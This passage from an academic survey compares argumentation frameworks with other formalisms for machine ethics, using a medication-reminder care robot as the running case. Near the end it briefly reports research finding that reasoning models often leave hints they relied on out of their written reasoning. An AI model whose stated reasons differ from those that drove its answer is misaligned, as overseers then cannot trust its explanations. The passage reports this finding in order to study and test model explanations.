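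This describes the signed form better than deletion does. Suppose the patient's request covers her daughter and neighbours as well as the nurse. The form removes only the nurse from the request, so the robot still has a reason not to tell the daughter. Deleting P removes that reason too. Faroldi suggests that an attenuator could subtract part of a reason's content and a disabler all of it. He acknowledges that philosophers usually think of both as acting on a reason's strength, which he sets aside.

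Subtraction and deletion also treat overlapping reasons differently. Attempted murder and murder are each reasons for punishment, but most people don't count the attempt again once the murder has succeeded. In Faroldi's model, adding the two reasons doesn't count the attempt twice if the content of the murder includes that of the attempt.

He favours the simplest version with the weaker test of support, partly because he thinks that adding a reason and then subtracting it restores the original support. This fails if the reasons overlap as the murder and the attempt do, because subtracting the murder also removes the content of the attempt, so nothing remains. Deleting the murder argument from an argumentation framework, however, would leave the attempt argument in place.

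### How credit depends on the encoding

Overlap matters for attribution because someone has to decide how many arguments a case contains. The table shows how the credit for the care robot's alert changes as the number of arguments against the privacy request grows. The calculations are original and use a score of 1 if V (report the missed dose) is accepted and 0 otherwise.

| Arguments against the request | Removal credit for each | Shapley value of each | Total Shapley value |
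| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| R and F | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| R, stated twice | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| R, stated twice, and F | 0 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

The change from the first row to the second is defensible because the form is a real second ground for the alert, so the alert no longer depends on the danger. The total Shapley value falls because the request defeats V only if it comes before every argument that answers it, which happens in a smaller share of the possible orders when there are more such arguments.

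But the third row describes the same moral situation as the first. One programmer might write "missing this dose endangers her life", and another might add "missing this dose could kill her" as a separate argument. The danger then loses all its removal credit. In the last row, the duplicate also halves the Shapley value of the form, from 1/6 to 1/12. A language model that extracts arguments from text could easily produce duplicates like this.

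One reply is to give credit to sets of arguments. If a program treats all the arguments against the request as one group, the group's removal credit is 1 and its Shapley value is 1/2 in every row. But this hides the difference between the danger and the form, which matters to a patient who disputes only one of them. It is better to group only the two statements of the danger, because the danger and the form then get 1/6 each, as in the second row.

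The mathematics doesn't determine which grouping to use. Naudot and colleagues include a weak principle that requires only that at least one grouping of the arguments gives the right total. Removal always satisfies it, because every argument except the topic can go into a single group. That grouping correctly attributes the result to all the other arguments together, but it doesn't show what any one of them contributed.

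Another reply is to fix in advance what counts as one argument. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend that each argument contain a single moral reason, which belongs to one person and connects one proposition with one value. Because their framework never adds reasons together, duplicates can't change its verdict, but they can still change the credit. If the assistant stores "smoked a cigarette" and "smoked in secret" as two propositions, each with a privacy weight of 3, it still keeps the secret when either is deleted, so both get a removal credit of 0. The designer now has to decide how to divide up propositions instead of arguments.

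Faroldi's account suggests merging two reasons if the content of one includes that of the other, which would handle the case of the restated danger. It helps less with reasons that overlap only partly. A sensible precaution is to choose the grouping before computing the credit, then check whether other reasonable groupings change which arguments appear important.

### Explanations that survive new facts

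Deleting arguments can't show that the smoker's consent would have changed the verdict. Di Florio and colleagues define a kind of explanation that takes missing facts into account. In their argumentation version of defeasible logic, a normative explanation of a conclusion is a minimal set of arguments that includes a justified argument for the conclusion and is enough to defend it. Each argument consists of facts and rules.

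An explanation is stable if it remains an explanation of the same conclusion whichever facts are added to the case. More precisely, let F be the known facts and R the rules. The explanation must still explain the conclusion under every consistent set of facts F′ such that F ⊆ F′ ⊆ Lit(R). Lit(R) contains the statements that appear as conditions in the rules but that no rule can establish or refute, together with their negations. The rules and their priorities stay fixed.

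One example is a law that forbids people from engaging in credit activities without a licence. A licence removes the prohibition, but an insolvent person is banned even with one. If someone has a licence and is insolvent, the insolvency and the resulting ban explain why she is not allowed to engage in credit activities. This explanation is stable because no rule overrides the ban. If the licence is the only known fact, it explains why she is allowed to engage in credit activities, but this explanation is unstable because she might turn out to be insolvent.

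Checking stability can take a lot of computation. A single set of extra facts that breaks the explanation proves it unstable, and a program can verify such a set quickly. Proving stability requires ruling out every such set. If the rules mention 20 unsettled facts, each of which could turn out true or false or stay unknown, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possibilities. Di Florio and colleagues state that checking stability is co-NP-complete and checking instability is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

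Stability can distinguish between grounds that get equal credit under removal. Suppose the care robot's rules allow the signed form to expire but contain no exception to the rule about danger. Of the two explanations for the alert, only the one that cites the danger should then be stable. The published definition doesn't give this result, because it requires the argument for the alert to be justified but not the arguments that defend it. An expired form could therefore remain part of an explanation as long as the danger kept the alert justified. Requiring every argument in the explanation to be justified would fix this.

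Even a stable explanation can depend on a bad rule, because the stability test adds only facts. Few moral explanations will be stable if the rules contain many exceptions. The person affected by a verdict may find it more useful to know which facts would invalidate the explanation than whether it is stable.

### How Jiminy explains its recommendations

Jiminy, the advisor that represents each stakeholder by a separate set of norms, bases its explanations on the framework that produced the recommendation. Liao and colleagues first explain how an argument reaches its conclusion. For example, the smart speaker should report the danger because the information it collected reveals a grave threat to society, and one of the user's norms requires devices to report such threats.

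The explanation then covers the opposing arguments, which Jiminy can present as a dialogue. The only argument against reporting is that it would fail to protect privacy, and Jiminy rejected this argument because it accepted the one for obeying the law. Liao and colleagues also want explanations to be contrastive, so Jiminy explains in the same way why it didn't recommend the other options.

The rest of the explanation depends on which stage resolved the dilemma. If relating the stakeholders' arguments was enough, the attacks between those arguments explain the result. If Jiminy also combined norms, the explanation should show whose norms went into each argument. If Jiminy applied its priority rules, the explanation must also include those rules and the attacks they removed or reversed.

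In the speaker example, those rules decide the outcome. Applying the removal test to each rule gives these results:

- Without the rule that puts the law above the user when there is a grave danger, the dilemma returns. The speaker can obey the law and report the danger, or it can protect privacy. It complies with the GDPR in both cases.
- Without the rule that puts the law above the manufacturer when the device collects data, the speaker can obey the law and comply with the GDPR, or it can collect data without permission. It reports the danger in both cases.

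A user who objects to losing her privacy should therefore challenge the first of these rules, which comes from Jiminy and not from any stakeholder. If the explanation included only the argument for obeying the law, she could not know this.

Liao and colleagues expect later stages to give more comprehensive explanations, because those stages involve more arguments and attacks. That isn't always an advantage, since they cite social science research suggesting that people expect an explanation to select one or two causes.

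### Whether the verdict governs the conduct

An attribution explains a formal verdict, and it explains what a machine did only if that verdict governed the machine's conduct. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, draw a similar distinction for courts. A causal explanation of a decision might cite the judges' political views or a bribe. A rational reconstruction gives the reasons that support the decision from the point of view of those who endorse it, and even someone who opposes the decision can give one.

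Rotolo and Sartor point out that a system that reasons from rules can build its explanation from the same inferences that produced its decision. For an opaque learned system, someone has to construct the arguments separately to imitate the decision. An attribution found by removing arguments could then be correct for the constructed framework but wrong about the machine.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, try to avoid this problem by making explanation a by-product of decision-making. Their hospital robot receives requests without knowing how urgent they are and must choose between answering a request and recharging its battery. For each situation consistent with what it knows, and each moral principle that applies there, it builds an argument about which options are permissible. The argument's force depends on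 how probable the situation is and how important the principle is. The robot stores the resulting graph so that people can later use it to explain the decision. Baum, Hermanns and Speith acknowledge that arguments derived afterwards for a black-box system may be rationalisations rather than the system's true reasons.

Even when moral arguments affect a machine's choice, they may explain only part of it. In a simplified version of the hospital robot, which assumes complete information, the robot uses moral principles to rule out impermissible options, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected utility. If answering and recharging are both permissible and the robot recharges, the moral arguments explain only why recharging was allowed, and the utility calculation explains why the robot chose it. The taxi in Alcaraz's pipeline is a greater problem because, once trained, it can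 operate without any of the stakeholders' arguments.

One can test faithfulness by changing the machine's inputs as well as the framework. If the care robot's alert depends on R or F, erasing the evidence for both from its records should stop the alert, but erasing the evidence for only one should not. If the robot behaves differently, something outside the framework is affecting its decision. A match between its behaviour and the framework across many varied cases is good evidence that the framework governs that behaviour.

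### Contesting a moral verdict

Faithfulness matters most to someone who wants to change a decision. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a design in which a language model suggests arguments and attacks, and a formal solver determines which arguments to accept. Suppose the system recommends a medicine because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the medicine treats. Because the recommendation comes from the solver, a physician can change it by adding the argument that the patient has a contraindication. The solver then recomputes the result and may recommend an alternative.

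Attribution can show people which objections are worth making. For example, attributing the care robot's alert to R and F together shows the patient that she has to defeat both.

Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes five grounds for challenging a machine that makes moral decisions:

- Ethical: it violates a moral theory, a principle or accepted guidelines.
- Epistemological: it relied on information that was false, incomplete or biased.
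- Explainable: it can't explain its decision adequately.
- Empirical: it has unintended results in practice, or doesn't work.
- Evaluative: people can't give it feedback, intervene or override it.

Attribution is most useful for challenging false information, since it can show which premises the verdict depends on. It is less useful when information is missing, because deletion can test only the information the machine already has. It also does not give anyone the power to override a decision.

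Aijaz acknowledges several practical limits on contesting a system. People usually start only after its public release, and in healthcare or warfare there may be no time. Such systems may also make millions of decisions about individuals before anyone challenges them, and the legal route for a challenge is often unclear.

### Evidence from users

A limited search found no study that tested whether people understand attributions of a moral verdict to individual arguments. Aijaz's framework is conceptual, and the psychological research that Marcos-Vidal and colleagues cite is about whether people trust contractualist reasoning, not whether they can tell why a machine reached its verdict.

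Faroldi cites research showing that people tend to overlook changes that remove something, even when removing is simpler and more beneficial than adding. Users may therefore not think to ask what the verdict would be without a particular argument. This evidence is indirect, but it is a modest reason to show them the answer.

A useful experiment would give people different attributions of the same verdict, then ask them to predict what the machine would do if a fact changed, or to identify which premise they would have to disprove to change the verdict. Asking only whether they trusted the machine would be a poor test, since people may also trust a convincing explanation unrelated to how the machine decided.

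## Comparison with other formalisms for machine ethics

The care robot is a small case for comparing argumentation with other formalisms. In its argumentation framework, V is the duty to report the missed dose and P is the patient's request for privacy. R (the danger to her life) and F (the signed form) each defeat P, so the robot alerts the nurse. Most other formalisms can reach the same verdict, but they differ in how much a designer has to write and in what the robot can later show the patient.

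### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its simplest common version, standard deontic logic, writes Op for "it ought to be the case that p". It adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic, and a rule that makes every theorem obligatory:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
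- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

The most direct encoding of the care robot case has two rules, missed → O(alert) and request → O(¬alert). Both conditions are true, so the program derives O(alert) and O(¬alert), which together contradict D. From this contradiction the program can prove any statement. Adding R and F doesn't help, because the logic is monotonic, so new premises never remove a conclusion. Dropping D doesn't help much either, because K and the rule about theorems still turn the two obligations into an obligation to do the impossible, and from there into an obligation to do everything.

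A designer can avoid this by writing the exceptions into the rules:

- request ∧ ¬danger ∧ ¬form → O(¬alert)
- missed ∧ (¬request ∨ danger ∨ form) → O(alert)

The program can now prove O(alert), and the proof serves as the explanation. One proof uses the danger and another uses the form, so deleting either fact alone does not change the verdict, as in the argumentation framework. But each new exception requires editing both rules. The robot also has to establish that there is no danger and no form before it can respect the patient's privacy, whereas a default applies until someone finds an exception.

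### Testing norms with LogiKEy

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a workbench for trying out different deontic logics. LogiKEy translates each logic into higher-order logic, a very expressive language that already has good theorem provers and model finders, so a designer can change the norms or the logic itself without building a new prover.

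One test combines three norms. A company ought to process personal data lawfully, it ought to erase any data it has processed unlawfully, and it ought to keep any data it has processed lawfully. The company has processed some data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, the first and third norms together imply, by axiom K, that the company ought to keep the data, while the second implies that it ought to erase the data. A model finder finds no way to make all the statements true, and a prover derives a contradiction within milliseconds. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, the prover also derives an obligation to kill someone called Mary.

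The same norms don't clash in Åqvist's system E, a conditional logic in which O(q/p) means that q holds in all the best situations where p holds. The duty to process data lawfully is about the best situations overall, while the duty to erase data is about the best situations in which it has already been processed unlawfully.

System E can also represent the care robot's obligations. Given a missed dose, the robot ought to alert the nurse. Given a missed dose and a request for privacy, it ought not to. If there is also a danger to life, it ought to alert the nurse, and the same holds if the form is present instead of the danger. These four obligations are consistent, but they don't settle the actual case, in which the danger and the form are both present. System E doesn't generally allow the step from O(q/p) to O(q/p ∧ r), because that would make exceptions impossible. The designer can either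 add a fifth obligation for the combined case or require the ranking of situations to be transitive. Benzmüller and colleagues confirm by machine that transitivity permits the step as long as p doesn't make ¬r obligatory. In an argumentation framework, the designer only needs to add F alongside R.

LogiKEy is especially good at checking norms. It can show that a set of norms is consistent and whether an obligation follows from them, and if the obligation doesn't follow, the model finder supplies a counterexample. An argumentation framework tolerates contradictory norms, which keeps the robot working but can also hide a drafting mistake. A designer could sensibly use both, and Benzmüller and colleagues describe embedding argumentation in LogiKEy as work in progress.

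Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question about it. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that this often didn't hinder their case studies, and that many questions fall into decidable fragments. For example, a program can always determine whether a formula is a theorem of propositional system E.

### Answer set programming and the event calculus

Answer set programming handles exceptions more directly. A program consists of rules that can include "not", meaning that the program has no way to derive something. Two rules are enough for the care robot:

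- alert ← missed, not privacy
- privacy ← request, not danger, not form

A solver looks for answer sets, which are stable, self-supporting sets of conclusions. Here it finds one, which contains "alert". If two rules block each other, there are two answer sets, one for each side of the dilemma. Dung showed in 1995 that logic programs are a form of argumentation, with answer sets corresponding to stable extensions. In a case that doesn't involve time, choosing between logic programming and argumentation therefore makes little difference to the verdict.

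The formalisms differ in how they handle time. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia built their ethical reasoners on answer set programming and the event calculus, in which a condition starts with one event and persists until another ends it. Suppose the patient misses a dose at 8:00, the danger begins at noon, and a nurse needs half an hour to arrive. A program with these facts can compare plans, such as reminding her at 9:00 and alerting the nurse at 11:00 if she still hasn't taken it. The four arguments V, P, R and F can't express that plan. Dennis and Perea del Olmo consider the answer set framework more powerful than their own Prolog program and note that it can model several ethical theories.

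An answer set lists what is true but doesn't record which rule beat which, so it explains little by itself. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) implements a definition of actual causation in answer set programming. This kind of attribution concerns events, so it can help determine whether the robot's silence at 9:00 caused the patient's collapse. An accident inquiry would also need attribution to arguments, to explain why the robot judged silence to be right.

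The deontic cognitive event calculus is also built on the event calculus, and adds operators for obligation and for attitudes such as belief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use it in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* to formalise the principle that a harm may sometimes be acceptable as a side effect but not as a means. Suppose an alert would embarrass the patient. The robot might accept the embarrassment as a side effect of getting help, or it might use the embarrassment to pressure her into taking the medicine. An argument that cites only the embarrassment is the same in both cases, so the designer of an argumentation system would have to add premises about what the robot is trying to achieve.

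### Governors and verified agents

An ethical governor, such as Ronald Arkin's, sits between a planner and the machine's motors and blocks proposed actions that break a constraint. For the care robot, one constraint could forbid silence when the patient's life is in danger. If the planner proposes silence, the governor rejects it and reports the constraint. This explanation is clear but incomplete, because the constraint doesn't mention the form. A governor that only blocks actions also has trouble with dilemmas. If V and P were constraints without exceptions, it would block both alerting and silence.

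Belief-desire-intention agents choose among stored plans according to their beliefs and goals. Louise Dennis and other researchers have built ethical reasoning into them. Their main attraction is that they can be verified. A model checker goes through every state that a model of the agent can reach and tests a property such as "if the robot believes that a person's life is in danger and that nobody has alerted a nurse, it decides to alert one". The result covers cases that no tester thought of. However, it applies only to what the robot does given its beliefs, so a faulty sensor can still lead a verified robot to do the wrong thing.

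In small domains, argumentation can provide some of the same assurance as model checking. A framework with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible situations, so a program can compute the verdict in every one. Unlike model checking, this method doesn't cover sequences of actions.

Verification also requires someone to state the property to be verified, which is hard in a dilemma. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, define a dilemma as a choice between two options, each supported by ethical reasons, where the agent can't take both and will regret either choice. They think the agent should consult several ethical principles and judge which option satisfies them best. A designer could use argumentation for that judgement and model checking for the few properties that nobody disputes.

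### Principles learned by GenEth

GenEth, the Andersons' hybrid system, gets its moral content from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions. It describes each action by how much the action satisfies or violates each duty, usually on a scale from −2 to 2. It then learns when one action is preferable to another through inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples.

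The learned principle is a list of clauses. Each clause gives a minimum difference for every duty, and an action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. GenEth starts with minimums so low that the principle accepts everything. It then raises them until the clauses together cover every preference the ethicists endorsed and none they rejected.

The Andersons' Value Driven Agent applies such a principle in a robot that looks after elderly people. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, analyse a case very close to this one: the robot has reminded a patient to take her medicine and she has refused. These are the scores for four of its six possible actions:

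| Action | Staying ready for work | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn her that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer now | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The principle has ten clauses. Under clause 7, an action that scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm is preferable even if it scores up to 2 lower on doing good and any amount lower on autonomy or readiness. This clause makes warning and notifying preferable to the other two actions. Clause 5 then makes warning preferable to notifying, because it prevents harm equally well and intrudes less, so the robot warns her.

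Clause 7 lets a small difference in harm outweigh any loss of autonomy, which is a striking moral principle for a care robot. It also means the signed form has almost no effect. The form could improve the autonomy score for notifying the overseer, but autonomy does not affect the choice between notifying and looking for another task. F would therefore get no credit for the preference for notifying, even if the patient thought it was the only thing that made the alert acceptable.

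Alcaraz and colleagues call GenEth's representation flat, because every consideration is a duty with a score and nothing corresponds to an undercutter or an attenuator. They also find its scores coarse. But GenEth can decide new cases, and it produces a principle in a logical language, which their own genetic algorithm doesn't.

### Translating a learned system into arguments

The Value Driven Agent could sort its actions but couldn't explain the order. Liao, Anderson and Anderson add explanations by translating the agent into assumption-based argumentation. The translation keeps the learned principle and turns each comparison the agent already makes into an argument.

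For each action that satisfies at least one duty, the agent assumes that the action's consequences are acceptable. Two kinds of rule then generate the arguments:

- An action rule: if the consequences of warning are acceptable, warn her.
- A principle rule: if the consequences of warning are acceptable and clause 7 applies, the consequences of charging are not acceptable.

In the refusal case, this gives four arguments for actions and six arguments against accepting some action's consequences. Reminding her again and trying to engage her satisfy no duty, so they get no arguments. Nothing attacks the argument for warning. The framework has no cycles, so all the standard semantics give the same single extension, in which warning is the only accepted action.

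Liao, Anderson and Anderson prove that whenever the agent has a unique best action, the framework has a unique complete extension, which is also the grounded one. The robot can explain that it didn't charge its battery because giving a warning prevents more harm, and that under clause 7 this matters more than readiness. The explanation leaves out doing good because both actions score −1 on it.

Removing a clause adds to this explanation only if the right topic is chosen. Without clause 7, the argument for warning is still accepted, so the clause gets no credit under a but-for test on that argument. But the argument for looking for another task is then accepted too, and the robot no longer has a unique best action. A user who asks why the robot didn't leave her alone is asking about the rejection of the other task, and when that rejection is the topic, clause 7 gets full credit.

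The translation also handles conflicting sensor readings. In a variant, the robot's sensors report that its battery is both low and fully charged, and that it is faulty. A separate framework accepts the low reading, because the full reading counts against it only if the battery is normal. The agent then recalculates the duty scores. Liao, Anderson and Anderson write that the principle rules stay the same, but their revised scores produce one more rule. Charging now beats looking for another task under clause 9, while looking for another task still beats charging under clause 4. The arguments for these two actions attack each other, but the argument for warning defeats both, so the robot still warns her.

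The explanation goes back only as far as the clause, because neither the agent nor its translation records which of the ethicists' cases led to clause 7. Liao, Anderson and Anderson leave this to future work. Someone who objects to the clause can therefore see what it does but not why it is there. Liao, Anderson and Anderson also cite an empirical study of expert systems in which justification changed users' attitudes more than other types of explanation did. This is a reason to offer justifications, but it does not show that users understand these ones.

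### Utilities and rewards

A utility maximiser assigns a value to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Suppose serious harm to the patient has a value of −100, an unwanted alert has a value of −5, and alerting the nurse prevents the harm. The robot should alert the nurse if 100 times the probability of harm is more than 5, which means a risk above 5%. If the patient has signed the form, an alert has a value of 0, and any risk above zero is enough.

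Expected utility handles risk much better than R does. In the argumentation framework, the missed dose either endangers her life or doesn't, and the framework treats a 1% risk the same as a 90% risk if both trigger the same rule. Utilities can also be added without extra machinery, and they extend easily to sequences of actions. The explanation is a sum, and changing one figure shows how much that figure matters.

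The difficulty with utilities is that someone has to decide that ignoring a request for privacy is, say, a twentieth as bad as serious harm, and the robot will then trade one for the other in any quantity. In argumentation, her signing the form undercuts the argument from her request, so no number of similar requests would count against an alert. A designer can imitate this by making utilities depend on circumstances, but then has to write the exceptions that argumentation would have represented explicitly.

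An agent can learn from rewards without a model of the world, but reward-based learning does not record the reasons for the agent's actions. Reason-based reinforcement learning and Alcaraz's taxi example supplement this learning with arguments that restrict what the agent may do.

### Asking a language model

A language model needs no encoding beyond a description of the case. It can identify considerations that nobody listed, such as a note that the patient is hard of hearing and may not have heard the reminder. Its reasons are also in ordinary language. Its coverage is much broader than that of any of the symbolic systems.

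A language model's verdicts can depend on things that shouldn't matter. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether the robot should alert the nurse and when asked whether it should stay silent.

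A language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures may be out of date, but they are a good reason to test a model's explanation instead of trusting it.

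To test whether a danger affects a language model's verdict, one can delete it from the description, ask again many times and compare the answers. This test gives no access to intermediate steps such as an undercut. In debate systems such as CHAL, a program can inspect the written claims and attacks, although a language model still adjudicates.

### The approaches side by side

The entries describe typical versions of each approach, and most have extensions that fill some of the gaps.

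| Approach | Conflicts and exceptions | Adding up reasons | Time and planning | Source of moral content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argumentation | Attacks and priorities | Only with weights | Must be added | Written or learned |
| Standard deontic logic | Conflicts are contradictions | No | Must be added | Written |
| Answer sets with event calculus | Default rules | Possible with numerical extensions | Built in | Written |
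| Governors and verified agents | Constraints or ranked rules | Usually no | Built into plans | Written |
| GenEth | Learned clauses | Thresholds, not sums | No | Ethicists' verdicts |
| Utilities and rewards | Trade-offs | Yes | Built in | Chosen values or rewards |
| Language models | Implicit | Implicit | Can propose plans | Training data and instructions |

| Approach | Noisy moral data | Verification | Main computational cost | Attribution |
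| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argumentation | Depends on the learning method | Exhaustive in small domains | Choice of semantics, number of arguments | To arguments and premises |
| Standard deontic logic | One contradiction ruins everything | Proofs and counterexamples | Proof search | To premises of a proof |
| Answer sets with event calculus | Not applicable to written rules | Exhaustive over bounded timelines | Search for answer sets | To rules or events |
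| Governors and verified agents | Not applicable to written rules | Model checking | Number of reachable states | To a constraint or plan |
| GenEth | Needs consistent cases | Correct on all training cases | Learning the clauses | To clauses, not to cases |
| Utilities and rewards | Can average out random errors | Feasible for small models | Number of states and actions | To changes in value |
| Language models | High tolerance | Testing only | Running a large model | To parts of the input |

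The conflicts column is mostly evidence against standard deontic logic. A robot that follows several norms will eventually face two that conflict. Standard deontic logic then makes everything obligatory, so it cannot guide the robot's choice. System E fixes much of this problem, so the objection does not apply to deontic logic as a whole.

Attribution is the best reason to prefer argumentation to utilities, rewards or language models. It is a weaker reason to prefer argumentation over answer set programming, where one can delete a rule and rerun the solver just as easily. Argumentation does add an explicit record of attacks between arguments, which lets a robot explain why an objection failed. Liao, Anderson and Anderson make a similar claim against deontic logic, whose proofs they expect to remain opaque to some users. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and a framework with a hundred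 attacks may be no easier to read than a proof.

The learned systems differ in how well they tolerate noise. Ethicists have to remove contradictions from GenEth's cases before it can learn, while Alcaraz and colleagues' algorithm can handle random errors. But GenEth's restriction is useful because when two cases contradict each other, the program prompts the ethicists to look for a duty or a finer distinction that they had missed, which an algorithm that averages over the contradiction would not do.

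### What the standard semantics cost

The cost of argumentation depends on the semantics and on the question. The table gives the long-established complexity classes for deciding whether a given argument is in at least one extension or in every extension of a finite framework:

| Semantics | In at least one extension | In every extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
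| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

A program can solve the P-complete problems in polynomial time, but no known method solves the others quickly in every case. A program can still quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem or a proposed counterexample to a coNP-complete one.

The hardest entry is Π₂ᵖ, which Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon established in 2002. A counterexample is a preferred extension that leaves the argument out. Even checking that a set is a preferred extension is hard, because the program has to rule out every larger admissible set. The two entries for the grounded semantics are the same because it has only one extension. That extension contains exactly the arguments that belong to every complete extension.

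For a robot that has to act within a second, this favours the grounded semantics, although that semantics leaves dilemmas undecided. Alcaraz and colleagues use a fast algorithm for it, and the running time of their learning program grew roughly linearly with the number of considerations, up to 100. The harder complexity classes describe worst cases, and modern solvers often do much better on ordinary ones. Answer set programming has no advantage here, since deciding whether an ordinary program without variables has an answer set is also NP-complete.

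These complexity classes take the set of arguments as input, so they leave out the work of building it, which can be greater. If a conclusion takes 20 steps and two different rules can supply each step, there are 2²⁰ arguments for it, or about a million. Defeasible logic reaches its conclusions without listing the arguments, which is one reason it scales well.

### Where argumentation is weaker

Planning is the clearest weakness of defeasible argumentation. An argument for an action normally concerns one choice, and Dennis and Perea del Olmo's program had sequencing failures when a case needed several. Atkinson and Bench-Capon address this by building arguments from a model of how actions change the situation, as they did for Hal and Carla. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest combining defeasible rules with a logic of action or with existing work on the ethics of plans.

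A simpler design has a planner generate whole plans and uses arguments to assess them. But a robot with six actions has 7,776 possible five-step plans, and arguments about only the next step can approve a step that leads to a dilemma later. The planner would need enough ethical information to generate good candidates, so it would handle part of the moral problem without arguments.

The lack of probabilities is a more fundamental gap. One reply is to estimate the risk outside the framework and use it as a weight, as Baldi and colleagues do for the patient who refuses her medicine. Another is probabilistic argumentation, which gives each argument a probability of belonging to the framework. If V and P are certain, F is absent and R has a probability of 5%, then V is accepted with a probability of 5%. That probability alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. A 5% chance that an alert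 is justified is enough if the patient might die, but not if she might only get a headache. The designer therefore also needs a measure of how bad each mistake would be, which brings back much of a utility calculation.

Defenders of argumentation can respond to concerns about scale by pointing to the grounded semantics and to methods for updating a framework without recomputing all of it, which Liao, Anderson and Anderson cite. The main obstacle is probably supplying the arguments, not computation. The examples in this literature have between four and a few dozen arguments, and people chose nearly all of them. A robot in a real care home would face considerations that nobody had written down. Language models could supply these, but errors in extracting them would then matter as much as the choice of semantics.

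There appears to be no common benchmark for these comparisons. Benzmüller and colleagues test on a data protection rule; Dennis and Perea del Olmo test on the case of Mrs A; Liao, Anderson and Anderson test on a refused dose; and Alcaraz and colleagues test on random graphs. An accuracy of 90% on random graphs can't be compared with a proof of consistency for the data protection rule.

Benzmüller and colleagues call for systematic comparisons of deontic logics on the same applications, preferably using implementations with a shared technical basis so that the comparisons are fair. Extending this to all the approaches here would require a set of cases with agreed verdicts, including some that unfold over time and some with uncertain facts. It would also require asking what would change each verdict, because two systems can agree on every case for different reasons.
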